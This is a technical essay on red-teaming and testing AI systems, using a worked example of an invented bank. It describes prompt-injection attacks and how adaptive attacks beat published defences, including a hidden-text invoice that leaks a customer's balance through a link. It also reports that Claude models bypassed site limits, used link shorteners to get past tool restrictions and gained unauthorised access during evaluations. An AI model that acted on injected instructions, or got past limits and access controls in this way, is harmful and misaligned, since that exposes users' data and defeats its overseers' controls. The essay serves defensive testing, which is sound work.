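Comparing each version only with the previous one also allows a slow decline in robustness. If each of ten changes raises the attack success rate by 0.3 percentage points, the rate goes from 2% to 5%, but detecting the first of those steps would take about 37,000 attempts per version. The team can avoid much of this problem by comparing every new version with one fixed reference version tested with a few thousand attacks.

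The rule against repeating a known failure is a regression test, which is standard in ordinary software. When an attack works, the team fixes the weakness, saves the attack and runs it again on every later version. Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* describes a feature that does some of this automatically by adding attacks that succeeded earlier against the same target to new tests. The feature isn't a dependable gate by itself, and a permanent file of saved attacks is safer. It combines old and new attacks and keeps only a set number of them, so it can drop a known failure. As of September 2025, it also looked for past failures only in a database on the local machine, and that database will be empty if the build server starts each test on a fresh machine.

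Regression tests for chatbots also have to account for replies that vary between runs. If an old weakness returns but shows in only 5% of runs, a single run of the saved attack will miss it 95% of the time. Running each of 20 saved attacks 59 times would reduce the chance of missing such a weakness to 5%, but an evaluator that wrongly flags one refusal in 200 would almost certainly raise a false alarm somewhere in the 1,180 replies. With one run each, the risk of a false alarm is about 10%. A person should therefore review each hit, which takes little time because the attack and the earlier failure are already on file.

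Of the four rules, this is the best candidate for a strict gate on every change, because it takes few resources to run and the developer can see exactly which attack worked when it blocks a release. It can't find anything new, so it needs an absolute limit alongside it. Comparisons between versions are more useful as a warning that prompts a larger test.

With 20 harmless changes a week, the 3% limit would cause about three false alarms every two weeks, and developers would soon learn to rerun the tests whenever a change is blocked. If the team allows up to three runs and accepts a change when any of them passes, the share of harmful changes that get through rises from 24% to 56%. The team should decide in advance how many extra runs a blocked change gets, and pool the results of all runs instead of discarding the earlier ones.

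## Microsoft and Google: human red teams and attacks that adapt

Saved attacks can show that an old weakness has come back, but somebody has to find the weakness first. At Microsoft, a team of people looks for weaknesses, using software to try many more attacks than they could by hand. Google has built programs that keep attacking new versions of its Gemini models and change their attacks when a defence blocks them.

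### PyRIT: parts for building an attack

PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) is Microsoft's free toolkit for red teams. It began as a collection of single-use scripts. While garak runs ready-made probes, PyRIT supplies parts that a tester combines. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six kinds:

- A target is anything that receives a message. It is usually the model under attack, but it can also be a mailbox or a web page that the model will read later.
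- A converter changes a prompt before PyRIT sends it, for example by translating it, encoding it or turning it into speech.
- A dataset supplies fixed prompts and templates for known jailbreaks.
- A scorer is PyRIT's evaluator and judges the replies.
- The memory stores every message, both before and after conversion.
- An orchestrator combines the other parts into an attack.

Suppose a red team tests whether the bank's chatbot will reveal another customer's balance. The orchestrator gives this goal to an attacking model, which writes the first message. The chatbot replies, and a scorer checks whether the reply contains a balance. If it doesn't, the attacking model reads the conversation and writes another message. The loop ends when the attack succeeds or reaches a set number of turns, which was five or eight in one of Microsoft's operations.

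Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated the loop on Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password. They tried four of the ten levels and report that PyRIT got all four passwords. On the third level, the chatbot spelled WAVELENGTH without its second E. The scorer checked only whether the reply presented something as a password, so it recorded a success. A person would easily guess the missing letter, but the word as given would not have opened the next level. When a program can check whether an attack met its goal, such as getting a working password, the test should check that directly.

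### What Microsoft leaves to people

Microsoft used PyRIT before releasing Phi-3, a family of small open models. The red team spent six weeks on 15 kinds of harm, and imagined attackers with two levels of skill:

| Attacker | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill | Plain harmful requests in English, which PyRIT sent in bulk | PyRIT ran the whole conversation |
| Moderate skill | Encodings, translations and public jailbreaks, which PyRIT sent in bulk | People wrote the messages by hand |

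The developers retrained the models to fix the problems the red team found, and the team tested the models again. After several rounds, harmful answers were less common in every category. Because the team's findings guided the retraining, this doesn't show how well the models would resist attacks the team hadn't tried.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains why Microsoft doesn't automate all of its red teaming. The red team starts with the harm that would matter most and works back to the ways someone could cause it. This requires knowing what the product is for, since the same model could help write short stories or summarise patients' records. This approach can also save effort. If a small model can't read Base64-encoded text, there is little point in testing whether it follows instructions hidden that way.

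People also judge answers in fields such as medicine, where Microsoft finds model-based scorers less reliable, and they consider how a reply might affect a user in distress. PyRIT generates variations of an attack, repeats the attack to estimate how often it works, and does simpler scoring, such as spotting hate speech.

One published case involved an application that used generative AI to process videos. The red team scanned the services behind it and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. By uploading a specially made file, an attacker could have made the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no access to the network.

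The weakness was in an outdated component rather than the language model, so a scanner could have sent the model thousands of hostile prompts without finding it. Someone had to look at the whole application to find it. Now that the weakness is known, a program can check for outdated components after every change.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report more than 80 red-team operations, covering over 100 products, between 2021 and October 2024. They present this work as eight lessons and five selected cases, without saying how many weaknesses people found and how many PyRIT found. The cases are good evidence that some weaknesses take a person to find, but they can't show what share of weaknesses that is.

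### Google's repeated attacks on Gemini

Google's engineers also began with manual attacks, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They found their first successful prompt injections against Gemini this way, but couldn't keep up with the pace of model development. They now run a set of automated attacks continuously against past, current and future versions.

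In a typical test, a user asks Gemini to summarise a meeting invitation. The earlier conversation contains the user's passport number, and the invitation contains hidden instructions from an attacker. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that would pass the correct number to the attacker. The evaluator can therefore be a simple program that checks whether the number is in the function call.

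The attacker has to write the hidden text without seeing the conversation, so Google tests each text on 500 conversations that the attack program didn't use during its search. A success rate of 60% means that one text stole the passport number in 300 of them. Google's three attack programs all revise their texts based on what the model does. Against an unprotected version of Gemini 2.0, a highly successful text cost less than $10 to make. The public product has further protections around the model.

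Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences in two rounds. In the first, they developed the attacks against the unprotected model and tried them on the protected one. In the second, they ran the attack programs again with the defence in place. The table gives the success rate of the best attack in each round.

| Defence | Attacks developed without the defence | Attacks developed against the defence |
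|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Markers throughout the untrusted text ("spotlighting") | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Rewording the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| A warning after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| A filter for improbable strings of words | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks its own answer | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| A second model compares the answer with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
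| A second model compares the answer with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Six of the eight defences did worse in the second round. The change could be much larger for a single attack program. One program's success rate against spotlighting rose from 18% to 82%.

For the other two defences, the new, adaptive attacks were weaker than the old ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the attack programs poor feedback without making the model much safer, which resembles gradient masking in image classifiers. A real attacker can use both old and new attacks, so only the higher figure in each row matters. The defence that uses a second model to read the untrusted text lets through 68.2% of attacks, but a team that ran only the adaptive attacks would have ranked it among the best.

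The last defence in the table did best. Its second model never receives the untrusted text, so the attacker can't address it directly. But in these tests an attack needed only one extra function call, and Shi and colleagues expect that the warning and the second-model checks may do worse against more complicated attacks. The warning also includes an instruction not to reveal private information, which gets in the way if the user wants Gemini to send a passport number to a travel agent.

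A defence that works on one model may also fail on the next. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting kept the success rates of all three attack programs to 3% or less, though the attacks hadn't adapted to it. Those tests used email instead of a calendar, so the comparison with the 75.2% in the table is rough. Still, a team that changes its model should test its defences again, even if it hasn't changed them.

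### What training on old attacks achieved

Google added successful attacks, with examples of the right response, to Gemini 2.5's training data. It then tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

If Google had stopped there, Shi and colleagues write, it would have overestimated the new model's robustness. They ran the attack programs again, this time against Gemini 2.5, and got these success rates:

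| Attack program | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Google reports an average reduction of about 47%, which is the average of the six falls in percentage points. The training helped a great deal against Beam Search, which adds random-looking words, but much less against attacks in ordinary language. The training data included attacks through the email function but not the calendar function, where TAP's success rate fell by only about five points, so an attacker would choose TAP.

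Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. The rate was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0, which had the warning but not the training. In this scenario, the warning provided most of the protection and the training added a little more.

Shi and colleagues also report that Gemini's general abilities improved greatly over successive versions, but its resistance to injection did not improve as much. Some models that followed instructions better were easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

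The percentages are for models from early 2025 and don't describe today's Gemini, but the problem with saved attacks still applies. When the bank's model provider releases an update, the success rate of the bank's saved attacks might drop from 20% to 4%. The update may have made the model safer in general, or the provider may have trained it on the same public jailbreaks that the bank's scanner uses. The bank can tell which happened only by developing new attacks against the updated model.

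### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

Google's study covered one company's model. Nasr and colleagues used several models to test the 12 defences mentioned in the first section, which came from many developers. They tested most of the prompt-injection defences in AgentDojo, a public test environment where an AI agent works with simulated emails, travel bookings and office chats. They compared a single fixed attack template with an automated search that could query each system up to 800 times. The rates below are shares of 80 test cases.

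| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI's filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
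| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a company that tested only with this attack would have given every defence a perfect score.

None of the defences stopped the adaptive search, but some helped. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting and PIGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to just under 50%, a difference too large to be chance with 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues expect an attacker with a larger budget could also reach a high success rate on that model.

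Filters can also reduce how much legitimate work an agent completes. The agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its legitimate tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI's filter. An agent that did nothing would resist every injection, so a team that tests a defence should run ordinary tasks alongside the attacks.

The defences that rely on training did no better. Meta SecAlign trains a model to ignore injected instructions. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and an adaptive attack against it succeeded on every harmful request in the test.

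On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without any information about the defence, and in 95% with a full description of it. A company can run the same comparison on its own product to find out how much of its protection depends on secrecy.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, attacks on such an agent were bound to fail. These designs can't do every task, because sometimes the next step depends on what an email says. But since the study left them out, it doesn't show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

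### Five hundred people against a search program

The same study included a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants attacked AI agents by writing text for the agents to read, and could watch what the agents did. Nasr and colleagues had results from both the contest and the automated search for 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

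The 100% is the combined result for the whole crowd. If 50 people each have a 10% chance of beating a given scenario and try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. A crowd of mediocre attackers can therefore outperform a good program.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, or about 22, compared with 20 for the search. The other two did worse than the search. The comparison is uneven in both directions because people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and the search had only one run at each. The organisers also didn't tell participants which defences they might face. The contest is strong evidence that a varied crowd finds attacks one program misses, but weak evidence that a single expert would.

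Often only a tiny share of submissions succeeded, about 0.2% in one challenge with GPT-5 Mini. That rate is hard to interpret as a measure of security because the contest rewarded the shortest successful text, and people kept submitting shorter versions after they had already succeeded. For the company that runs the agent, whether a working attack exists matters more than how many attempts failed.

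Contests also produce attacks that a company can reuse. Nasr and colleagues cite several earlier contests in which skilled people outperformed automated attacks, including a large 2025 competition for attacking AI agents, run by the security company Gray Swan. But a contest needs prizes, an audience and a copy of the system that is safe to attack, and its results go out of date. Most companies could hold one before a major launch but not after every update.

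### Why Dreadnode's figures favour automation

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) came to a very different conclusion in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, a website with challenges in hacking AI systems. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, counting each user's work on one challenge as a single case, however many messages it took. Users solved 69.5% of the cases that involved automation and 47.6% of those that were purely manual.

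In more than half of the "automated" cases, the user also worked by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining the two, with people thinking of promising attacks and programs trying out the variations. That is sensible advice, but these success rates don't support it. Users may have started mixing methods only when a challenge turned out to be hard, so the lower rate for mixed cases doesn't refute the advice either.

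A bigger problem is that the comparison partly measures persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. If an attack works on 0.5% of tries, eight tries succeed about 4% of the time and 472 tries about 91% of the time, even if every message is equally good. The way Mulla and colleagues sorted sessions adds to this. As a first step, they labelled sessions with 10 or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who typed three messages out of curiosity and left would count as a manual failure.

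The users who wrote programs may also have been more skilled to begin with. But people tend to automate when a challenge is difficult, which would make automation look worse than it is. The study therefore shows that persistent attackers who use programs do well, but not that a company should replace its experts with automation.

Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues point out that this comparison is also biased, because people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes.

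Dreadnode has since introduced an AI agent that assembles the attacks itself, described in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026). A tester describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of changing a prompt and 130 scorers, then runs the attack and writes a report. Dheekonda and colleagues say this reduces weeks of work to hours, because testers using PyRIT, garak or Promptfoo have to write code or configuration files and rebuild them when an attack fails.

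The saving in setup time is plausible, and Dheekonda, who co-wrote both of Microsoft's papers, knows the older method well. In a case study on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, the agent reached an attack success rate of about 85% without any human-written code. This shows that the agent can run known attacks on a vulnerable model, but not whether it would have found the outdated video program in Microsoft's case, which required a different idea of what to attack.

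In their review, Srivastava and colleagues at the IT services company Infosys also argue for automation. They describe manual red teaming as slow, expensive and inconsistent, and favour automated testing with people setting the strategy. Cost and speed are their strongest arguments, since no team of people can repeat thousands of attacks after every update. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation could limit how much expertise people develop. The paper compares red teaming to content moderation, where people spend their days looking at harmful material. Sparing testers some of that material is a good reason to automate, but a company that automates all the routine work may later struggle to find people who can do the difficult part.

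Nearly everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in it. Dreadnode benefits if companies decide they need automated attacks, and Infosys could offer automated testing to its clients. Two of Nasr's co-authors on the study of 12 defences work for HackAPrompt, which runs contests and benefits if human attackers still outperform automated ones. Microsoft and Google gain a reputation for care by publishing their methods. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and some of the results are awkward for the companies that produced them. Google's staff reported the 94.6% figure for Gemini 2.5, and several of them helped write the study in which attacks got past Model Armor, a Google product.

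A fairer experiment would give testers of similar skill the same system and the same number of hours, with automated tools for half of them, and count the different weaknesses each group found. None of these studies did that. Until someone does, the time automated attacks take is a better guide to when to use them. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. With a limit of 200, attacking 29 scenarios takes at most 5,800 runs of the agent, or about 16 hours at ten seconds each. A company can do that every week and save its experts' time for parts of the system that no automated tool has been set up to attack.

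## The three tiers combined: a worked programme for one product

The invented bank from earlier sections has two systems to protect. The first is a fraud classifier that scores every card payment and blocks those that look fraudulent. It is built from decision trees, and the bank retrains it every week on recent payments, customers' reports of fraud and labelled payments from a data supplier. The second is the chatbot, which is now an agent that can read documents customers upload and look up their accounts, but can't move money. It runs on a language model hosted by an outside provider.

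Every figure about the bank in this section is an assumption. The classifier scores 1,000 payments a second, a test conversation with the agent takes ten seconds, and ten conversations can run at once.

| | Per-change tests | Scheduled tests | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any change to a model, prompt, tool, data or code, including the weekly retraining | Every night, with longer tests weekly, monthly and quarterly | Twice a year, and before a major launch or redesign |
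| Fraud classifier | 500 known frauds, up to 100 edits to each; checks on new training data | Weekly: 2,000 frauds, up to 1,000 edits to each. Quarterly: simulated poisoning | People plan thefts that the automated edits don't include |
| Agent | 20 saved attacks, 16 times each; 60 ordinary tasks | Nightly: 300 saved attacks, 20 times each. Weekly: adaptive search. Monthly: 60 held-back attacks | People attack through the chat, documents and surrounding software |
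| Time | About 7 minutes | 100 minutes on most nights, 12 hours for simulated poisoning | Two weeks for four people |
| Pass rule | The classifier still stops 70% of the frauds after the edits; no saved attack works again; the agent completes at least 57 tasks | Neither system does significantly worse than a fixed reference version; no attack reveals a customer's data | The bank has fixed every serious finding, or an executive has accepted the risk in writing |
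| Who acts on a failure | The developer who made the change | The security team, the next morning | The product's owner |

The test edits payments only in ways a thief could, such as changing the amount, the time or the shop. A thief can't change the account's age or the customer's earlier purchases, so the bank needs a tool like URET that accepts rules about valid inputs. Cutting a £900 payment to £1 would probably evade the classifier but gain the thief almost nothing, so the bank counts an attack as successful only if the edited payments still steal at least 80% of the original sum, for example as nine payments of £100.

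A failed per-change test stops a release, but when a scheduled test fails there may be no release to stop, because customers are often already using the system. The bank should therefore decide in advance which features, such as document uploads, the security team may switch off at short notice.

The bank should repeat the red-team exercise when it redesigns the agent, as well as every six months, because a redesign can open new routes for an attacker. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating red teaming especially when an application's structure changes. If the bank starts letting the agent move money, it shouldn't wait for the next half-yearly exercise to test the agent again.

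### A copy of the bank to attack

These tests try to make the agent misbehave, so the bank can't safely run them on the live system. A successful attack there could send a real customer's balance to a stranger.

Models can also affect real systems when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Claude also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, but it has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*,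 2026).

Telling a model that it is in a test environment doesn't isolate it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four serious cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The search missed some transcripts from runs with internet access, and the fourth case, from January 2026, came to light only in August.

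The bank should therefore enforce isolation with network rules and test those rules. Before each run, a script can try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it connects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

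The test copy contains invented customers, a mock account tool and passwords that work nowhere else. But a mock tool returns whatever the tester wrote, so it can't show whether the real one ever returns the wrong customer's account. The bank has to test the real tool's permission checks separately, again with invented accounts.

The classifier needs isolation for a different reason, to keep test payments out of its training data. Suppose the weekly search finds 200 edited frauds that the classifier lets through, and the bank's systems record them as genuine payments. At the next retraining, the classifier would learn that such payments are harmless, and the bank would have poisoned its own model. The code-execution flaws in ART's pipeline component are another reason to isolate the test machine from all other systems.

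### From one invoice to a permanent test

On the third day of an exercise, a red-team member uploads an invoice and asks the agent to summarise it. The invoice contains instructions, in white text on a white page, to end the summary with a link labelled "full invoice" and to put the customer's balance in the link's address. If the customer clicks the link, the balance goes to whoever sent the invoice. The attack works on the second try, then fails three times in a row.

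The finding is still only an anecdote. So that a colleague who wasn't there can repeat the test, the tester saves the file, the conversation, the system prompt, the model version, the settings and the account tool's replies. The invented customer's balance is £4,317.62, so a simple program can look for those digits in any link. In 50 more tries, the attack works nine times, or 18%, though with so few tries the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 31%.

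A developer adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to ignore instructions in documents, and the invoice attack then fails in all 50 attempts. The red team has also written 60 variants of the document, combining five file types, four wordings and three ways of leaking the balance. The team holds back the 12 spreadsheets and adds the other 48 documents to the scheduled tests, which takes 16 more minutes a night. Seven of the 48 still succeed despite the new instruction.

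The developers then change the application itself to remove outside web addresses from the agent's answers. None of the 48 variants works any more, but the agent now fails four of the 60 ordinary tasks because some customers had asked for the tax office's website. Because the agent completes only 56 tasks, the per-change tests block the release until the developers add a list of approved addresses.

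Finally, the team adds the original invoice and three of the seven stubborn variants to the per-change tests. Running all four attacks 16 times each takes about a minute. If the original weakness returned at its old strength, 16 runs would have a 96% chance of showing it at least once. To keep the number of saved attacks in these tests at 20, the team moves four older ones to the nightly run.

### Why a fixed suite loses value

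The saved attacks become a worse measure of security as developers work to pass them. This happens even if nobody cheats, because developers fix the failures they can see and, when choosing between two versions of a prompt, keep the one that passes.

Luck adds to the effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 wordings of the system prompt with 300 attack attempts each. If the true attack success rate is 5% for every wording, the one with the lowest measured rate will still score a little under 3% on average. Retesting that wording would correct this error, but it wouldn't reveal that a fix works only against the exact attacks in the suite.

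Held-back attacks can reveal that. The bank keeps 60 attacks that the developers never see, including the 12 spreadsheets. Holding back a whole file type is better than choosing 12 variants at random, because a random choice would leave near-copies of every held-back attack in the visible suite. The bank's results over a year might look like this:

| Month | Success rate, saved attacks | Success rate, held-back attacks | New weaknesses from adaptive search |
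|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6% | 6% | 5 |
| April | 3% | 5% | 4 |
| July | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| October | 0% | 5% | 4 |

The two columns besides saved attacks suggest that the agent has barely improved, but a manager who saw only the saved attacks would think the problem was solved. Google saw something similar with Gemini 2.5, which resisted most of the old attacks but did much worse against some newly developed ones.

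Held-back attacks also become less useful as tests if the developers read the conversations in which they succeeded, because the developers can then tune the agent to stop those attacks. Someone outside the product team should run the held-back tests and give the developers only the success rate. When an attack succeeds, the developers need details to fix the weakness, so the bank can reveal that attack, move it to the saved suite and have the red team write a replacement. Because held-back attacks pass through the model provider's servers, the bank should also make sure its contract forbids the provider from training on them.

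### Adaptive search with CART

An adaptive search is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of attacks. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method from Microsoft Research that could serve as the bank's weekly search. In each round, the program picks a type of risk and an attack strategy, one model (the Challenger) writes a test, the target replies, and another model (the Judge) evaluates the reply. The Judge's verdict influences the choice of the next test.

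The first rounds mostly try each type of risk once. After that, the program has to balance known weaknesses against types of risk it has hardly tested. For a type with n tests and f failures, it draws a random number

θ ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and tests the type with the highest number. The average draw is (f + 1)/(n + 2). A type with two failures in four tests averages 50%, and one with two failures in 38 tests averages 7.5%. A type that has passed its only test averages 33%, and its draws vary widely, so it still gets a turn now and then. The Challenger must also vary features such as the language, the role or the format, since it might otherwise send near-copies of one successful attack.

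Zhang and colleagues compared CART with replaying fixed test cases on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Every model with a replay result had a higher failure rate under CART. The gap was largest for agents with mock tools, where replay found almost no failures.

These failure rates are a weaker measure of the models' security than they seem, because the search concentrates on weak spots. In one run of 99 rounds, 58 of the 87 tests after the initial coverage went to two of the 12 types of risk. If a model fails half the tests for two types and none for the other ten, spreading the tests evenly gives a failure rate of 8%, but putting two thirds of them on the two weak types gives 33%. Some failures also aren't security problems, since the types include made-up facts and refusals of harmless requests.

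The study also didn't include a search that writes new tests without learning from earlier ones, so part of CART's advantage could come just from fresh prompts. Zhang and colleagues propose a comparison with randomly expanded test sets as future work. They also caution that they have no confidence intervals and can't separate the contributions of the method's parts.

CART's results depended heavily on the choice of Challenger. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, Zhang and colleagues tried every pairing of seven Challengers and seven Judges. Replaying the fixed cases gave failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the Judge. CART's rates ranged from 8.1% to 77%. They averaged 58% with GPT-5.5 as the Challenger and no more than 26% with any other model. With a weak Challenger, the bank's weekly search might find few failures even in a badly protected agent.

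The rate also depended on the Judge. With GPT-5.5 writing the tests, it was 28% when Claude judged the replies and 77% when Gemini did. Part of this gap may arise because each verdict affects the later tests, which led the searches in different directions. The bank can try several Challengers to find more weaknesses, but it should compare rates only between runs with the same Challenger and Judge.

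Short runs are unreliable too. When Zhang and colleagues tracked the rate during seven runs, it changed substantially at first, but by no more than 1.5 percentage points between 225 and 285 cases. The bank therefore runs 300 rounds a week. Each round depends on the previous one, so the rounds can't run at the same time, and at 30 seconds each they take two and a half hours.

The bank doesn't use CART's failure rate as a gate. A person reviews the failures and groups those with the same cause, and each new weakness then goes into the saved tests through the same steps as the invoice. A week without new weaknesses is a mildly good sign, but it could also mean that the Challenger has stopped producing new kinds of attack.

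### Threats that no tier tests

Listing the threats against the tiers shows what the programme leaves out:

| Threat | Per-change tests | Scheduled tests | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief adjusts payments to avoid detection | Short search | Long search | Attacks by hand |
| Criminals open accounts and report stolen payments as genuine | Label check | Simulated poisoning | **Empty** |
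| The data supplier poisons the training data | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Criminals learn the classifier's limits from many small payments | **Empty** | **Empty** | Attacks by hand |
| A customer jailbreaks the agent | Saved attacks | Saved attacks, adaptive search | Attacks by hand |
| An uploaded document contains hidden instructions | Saved attacks | Saved attacks, adaptive search | Attacks by hand |
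| The provider changes the language model without notice | **Empty** | Nightly run | **Empty** |
| The provider's language model has a backdoor | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| The document reader contains outdated software | Version check | Version check | Attacks by hand |

Eleven of the 27 cells are empty. Some of these gaps matter less because the test belongs in another tier, as with silent model updates, which are best caught in the nightly run. The two rows with no tests at all are more worrying.

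The bank checks its supplier's files for tampering and suspicious labels, but a dishonest supplier could pass both checks by leaving out most examples of one type of fraud, because every remaining record would be correct. ART's two detectors for poisoned data wouldn't help because they need a neural network, and the simulated poisoning doesn't examine the supplier's files. The bank can buy data from a second supplier and compare the mix of frauds, or train the classifier with and without each supplier's data.

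A backdoor in the language model is even harder to find, because the bank can't run Microsoft's scanner on a hosted model. The bank should therefore limit the damage a backdoor could do. If ordinary code restricts the account tool to the logged-in customer's data, a backdoored model can't use the tool to read anyone else's account.

With at least one test for seven of the nine threats, the bank could still report 78% coverage of threats.

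### OWASP's manual and the AI Act

The bank wrote the list of threats itself and may have overlooked some, so an outside list is a useful check. OWASP, an organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual divides red teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP also emphasises reproducible findings, which the path of the invoice provides.

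The comparison shows that the bank's tests don't cover persistence, which in penetration testing usually means keeping access after the first break-in. An attacker might get the agent to save a hidden instruction in its notes about a customer and follow it in a later conversation. The tests would miss this because they start every conversation from scratch. The bank should add tests that run over two conversations, with the attack in the first and the check in the second.

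Impact assessment is missing as well. After the red team found the invoice attack, nobody asked whether criminals had already used it. The bank could check by searching its records of real conversations for links that contain customers' balances. The manual covers generative AI, so the bank needs other guidance for the fraud classifier.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and evasion among the attacks that protective measures must address where appropriate. The bank tests for evasion, but the two threats it doesn't test for are the two forms of poisoning.

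Article 15 probably doesn't apply to either system, though. Annex III lists judging people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but exempts detecting financial fraud. It also doesn't list agents that only answer customers' questions. The agent would probably become high-risk if the bank let it assess loan applications, so the bank should check the legal classification whenever it gives the agent a new task.

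It would also have some time to prepare. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed those for high-risk systems. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

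The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI system providers, and the others were still in development. The Act presumes that a system that conforms to a published harmonised standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. Until there is one for cybersecurity, a bank with a high-risk system has no official figure for how many attacks to run or what success rate is acceptable, and will have to justify its own choices.

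## GreyZone: how much four red-teaming tools found

When a tool attacks an agent and reports no weaknesses, either the agent resisted or the tool was too weak to find one that exists. The bank in the previous section couldn't tell which. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from November, evaluates attack tools instead of agents by running each tool on the same set of agents. It confirms each success from the application's own records instead of relying on the tool's report.

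The four tools were PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and the service documented in Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming*. The Dreadnode service has an AI agent that assembles its own attacks. DeepTeam, an open-source tool described in Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, generates attacks and has a language model mark each answer as a pass or a fail.

### Ten applications and 46 scenarios

Zhou and colleagues chose ten third-party open-source applications in which an agent can take consequential actions, such as spending money or disclosing private data.

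| Application | What the agent does | Where the attacker can write | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letta Code | Writes code on request | Issue threads | 3 |
| Clawith | Assists a company's staff | Group chat | 5 |
| Inbox Zero | Handles email | Emails | 3 |
| Alpaca | Trades on financial markets | News, posts, listings | 6 |
| Commonly | Helps a team work together | Team messages | 6 |
| Shopware | Helps shoppers and merchants | Reviews, listings, invoices, notes | 5 |
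| Banking Assistant | Answers account questions and pays bills | Chat, invoices | 2 |
| Smart Home | Controls devices in a house | Camera feed, web pages, device notices, metadata | 6 |
| kubectl-ai | Manages a cluster of computers | Event messages, logs, tool output | 6 |
| ZerePy | Posts on social media and makes cryptocurrency payments | Posts and replies | 4 |

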